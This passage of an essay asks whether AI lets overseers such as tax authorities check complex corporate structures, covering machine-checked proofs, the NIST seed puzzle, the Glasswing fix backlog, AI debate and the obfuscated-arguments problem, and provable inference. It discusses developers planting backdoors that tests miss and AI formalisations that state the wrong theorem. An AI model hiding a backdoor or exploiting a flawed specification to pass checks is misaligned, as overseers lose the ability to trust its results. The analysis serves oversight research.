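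AI could even help the overseer. If it sped up all the checking tenfold while a fifth of the production cost stayed fixed, 145 hours per examination would be enough. Premise 3 therefore needs rewording to state that the overseer loses ground if AI can do a smaller share of the overseer's work than of the firm's.

Hearings, legal proof, deadlines and access to records are the parts of checking that AI is least likely to change. A firm has a right to answer an accusation, and officials need evidence they can defend in court. A foreign bank may take months to hand over records that AI could read in seconds. But these requirements give a firm a reason to add layers to its structure only if each layer adds to the work. If one hearing covers the whole structure, a tenth layer doesn't make it much longer.

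Records could easily grow so that an overseer has to request them one company at a time. Suppose each company's records name only the company above it, and each request takes 45 days to answer. An overseer with a three-year deadline can get through only 24 layers, however fast its AI reads. A legislature could solve this by pausing the deadline while the overseer waits for an answer.

Nobody has measured how much of an overseer's or a firm's work AI could take over, so any choice among these cases is a guess.

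### What AI has made cheaper to check

Software provides the best evidence that AI can make checking less work. Programmers often test a program by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and waiting for it to crash. This can find bugs but can't prove that none remain. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to turn such tests for 123 open-source software libraries into mathematical proofs of a kind that used to take experts years.

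The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude proved that 239 test programs built from the libraries would finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a simplified model of a computer and don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

Keles (2026) mentions in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude's proofs ran to a billion lines. No person could read that much, but a program called Rocq checked every step. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if AI writes nonsense in a proof, because it will be rejected by a proof checker, a small program that people have verified separately.

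Length therefore protects much less against this kind of checking than against a human examiner. In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old problem about prime numbers. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted the proof's 17.4 million lines. An overseer could likewise be sure that a claim is true without anyone understanding why.

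AI has also worked out the origin of numbers that a government agency never explained. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) concerns the "seed" numbers used in a US standard for digital signatures from 2000. The National Security Agency supplied them without saying where they came from, and some people suspected a backdoor. The best-known story was that an employee had generated them from a joke phrase, and someone had offered a bounty for the answer.

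*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude solved the mystery in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. A year has only about 32 million seconds, so a computer can quickly try every possible starting time in a decade. Anyone can now reproduce the seeds, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) lists a few details that remain unexplained, including one seed and the reason for skipping some usable candidates.

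This puzzle was unusually well suited to AI because the seeds were public and a correct answer was easy to confirm. But an overseer that wants to know why a firm set up a company in 1998 can't check its answer by reproducing a number, and it may need a document that only the firm holds.

Searching for an unknown flaw can also be expensive, even when it is fast. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The weakness halves HAWK's effective key strength, and experts had missed it in years of review. The search cost about $100,000. At that price, examining 1,000 firms equally hard would cost an overseer about $100 million.

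All of this evidence comes from software and cryptography, so applying it to companies is an extrapolation. Nobody in these cases was using AI to make the checker's work harder, but a firm might design its structure to defeat the overseer's AI.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

An overseer also has to act on what it finds. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses Mythos to look for security flaws in important software. In November, the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public record of the results. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were labelled "fixed". According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

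By these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws in those two groups. The gap was growing, because Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September. Maintainers have to check each report before acting on it, and some reports are wrong or trivial. Maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe real vulnerabilities.

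The count of 217 repairs is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's record covers only open-source software. If a partner such as Microsoft finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, that repair isn't in the record. VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of recorded fixes. Developers usually have a repair ready before they publish a vulnerability, so many of these had probably been fixed too, though thousands of reports were still waiting.

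Overseers could face the same kind of queue. The IRS did when it found balance-sheet discrepancies that it never followed up with examinations. AI that found more problems would lengthen the queue unless the agency also had more agents.

Unlike software maintainers, an overseer can order the firm to fix the problem. But it usually has to prove its case first, which again requires hearings and legal evidence.

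### When neither side can find the false step

If people can't follow a complex case, two AI systems could debate it in front of a human judge. The firm's AI would defend the arrangement and the overseer's AI would attack it. If the firm's argument contained an error, the overseer's AI could point to it, and the judge would need to check only that step.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious difficulty with this idea, known as the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that contains a false step without knowing which step is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the error.

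For example, suppose a 1,000-digit number is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the honest debater has to guess which range to dispute. The debaters then divide that range into ten smaller ones, and so on, until a range is small enough for the judge to search. The honest debater has almost no chance of guessing correctly every time, so the judge will probably search a range without a factor and side with the dishonest debater.

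In this case the honest debater could show the judge the test, but many disputes can't be settled that way. A firm's AI might produce a 1,000-step argument that a group of companies owes no tax, and the overseer's AI might have good reason to doubt the conclusion but be unable to identify which step is wrong. The flaw could be much easier to create than to find, as with the dense patches in rigged CDOs.

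In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different kind of debate that reduces this problem. One AI is the "prover" and the other is the "estimator":

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

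The estimator no longer has to find the false step. If one of 1,000 steps is false, the estimator can give each a 99.9 percent probability of being true. The prover gains little by disputing any of these estimates, because it doesn't know which step is false either.

A convincing argument must also be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities can't overturn its conclusion. Suppose the firm's conclusion requires all 1,000 steps to be true. If the probability of each step drops from 100 to 99.9 percent and the errors are independent, the probability that all of them are true drops to 37 percent, so the argument isn't stable.

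Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. But some true claims may have no stable argument. An honest firm with a very long chain of ownership might have to simplify that chain or provide independent evidence, such as bank records that confirm the total income.

The proof concerns debates between AI systems in general, so applying it to regulation is another extrapolation. The proof also assumes a judge who can settle the smallest claims correctly, but a judge who has seen only the firm's own records may not be able to tell whether a payment took place.

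### Who would have the stronger model?

Most firms have to use AI models that developers sell to anyone, so an overseer could buy the same ones. But a public agency may not be able to match a firm's computing power, because a rich firm could spend far more on running the models.

AI developers and their partners can get stronger models before others do. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to important industry partners and open-source developers, so that they could start protecting their systems before similar models became widely available. The model that explained the seeds was an internal one. Developers also file tax returns and answer to regulators. A developer that kept a much stronger model to itself might be able to create arrangements that its overseers could not understand, even with their own models. Nobody has documented a case of this.

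Anthropic expects powerful models to help attackers in the short term if developers release the models carelessly, but to help defenders more in the long run because defenders can fix bugs before releasing their code. That forecast doesn't fully apply to overseers, who often first see a structure after the firm has built it.

An overseer could ask a developer for its strongest model, but would then depend on a firm it oversees. The developer might, for example, secretly substitute a different model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that could prevent this. The developer commits to a particular model and then provides a cryptographic proof that each answer came from it.

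Such a proof wouldn't show that the model was honest, because every proof would still be valid if the developer had planted a backdoor before committing to the model. The overseer's own tests might not reveal the backdoor either, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed. The overseer could compare the model's answers with those of rival developers' models, or run a model with published weights on its own computers, but these alternative models might be weaker.

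An overseer whose AI is weaker than the firm's is at less of a disadvantage when it has a proof to check. A small program can check a proof produced by a much stronger system, but finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out may require a system about as capable as the one used to hide it. An overseer with weaker AI therefore has good reason to require the firm to provide a proof.

### Refusing what a firm can't prove

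Burden shifting could go much further if AI made proofs easy to produce. For example, a law could require every dollar of a partnership's income to reach named taxpayers exactly once, and the tax authority could write this rule as code. A firm with 200 tiers would have to submit a proof that its structure followed the rule, and without a proof it would lose its tax benefits. The authority's computer could check the proof with little human work, so extra tiers would mostly add work for the firm.

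Premise 4 would be false in this system, because an overseer could reject an arrangement without understanding it. But a tax authority would first need the legal power to do so.

Firms normally object that such requirements cost too much. Ohm argues that this objection will disappear as AI takes over compliance work, and supports this with a survey of the duties in the European Union's AI Act. The survey shows that AI could do much of the work, but it doesn't measure the savings. If the savings were smaller than Ohm expects, honest firms with few resources would suffer most. Like honest sellers of CDOs, these firms might also have to rebuild arrangements that nobody can feasibly prove sound.

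Laws that assume everyone has AI could help firms too. Ohm describes a German copyright case in which a Hamburg court reasoned that a website's terms of service, written in ordinary language, could count as a "machine readable" ban on copying its images because current AI can understand such terms. A firm might similarly argue that it had properly disclosed a fact buried in five terabytes of documents because the overseer's AI could have found it. This argument goes well beyond the Hamburg case, but accepting it would weaken rules that require firms to disclose important facts clearly.

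A proof also covers only what someone has specified. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain that a proof checker can't verify whether a formal description matches the real system, or whether the proved statement is the one people wanted. Their company sells formal verification and benefits from demand for careful specifications, but they cite several studies that support the point.

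In one example, researchers gave an AI system the false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system translated the statement into formal language but added the condition that *x* must be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

Such errors are common. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5 percent of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements passed the software's checks, but only 60.5 percent had the right meaning. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

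A firm could exploit the same weakness deliberately. It might prove it owes no tax by assuming that none of its partners are related, when two of them are. Enron could have proved that outsiders supplied 3 percent of Chewco's capital by leaving out the $6.6 million in cash that protected most of their money. The overseer would therefore have to write the specification itself, decide which assumptions to allow, and check the facts against bank records or other independent sources.

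Writing the specification would take a lot of work, but the overseer would have to do it only once for each rule. It would still have to check the facts for every firm. Some legal standards, such as the economic substance doctrine, would also be very hard to turn into code. Firms would look for arrangements that satisfied the published specification but defeated its purpose, so the overseer would have to keep revising it.

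Each revision could make the specification longer. Ohm warns that cheap compliance could tempt governments to write laws that people can't understand, which could produce "warrens of arbitrage, fraud, and unfair competition". If officials could no longer understand the specification, they couldn't tell whether a firm with a valid proof had done what the law intended.
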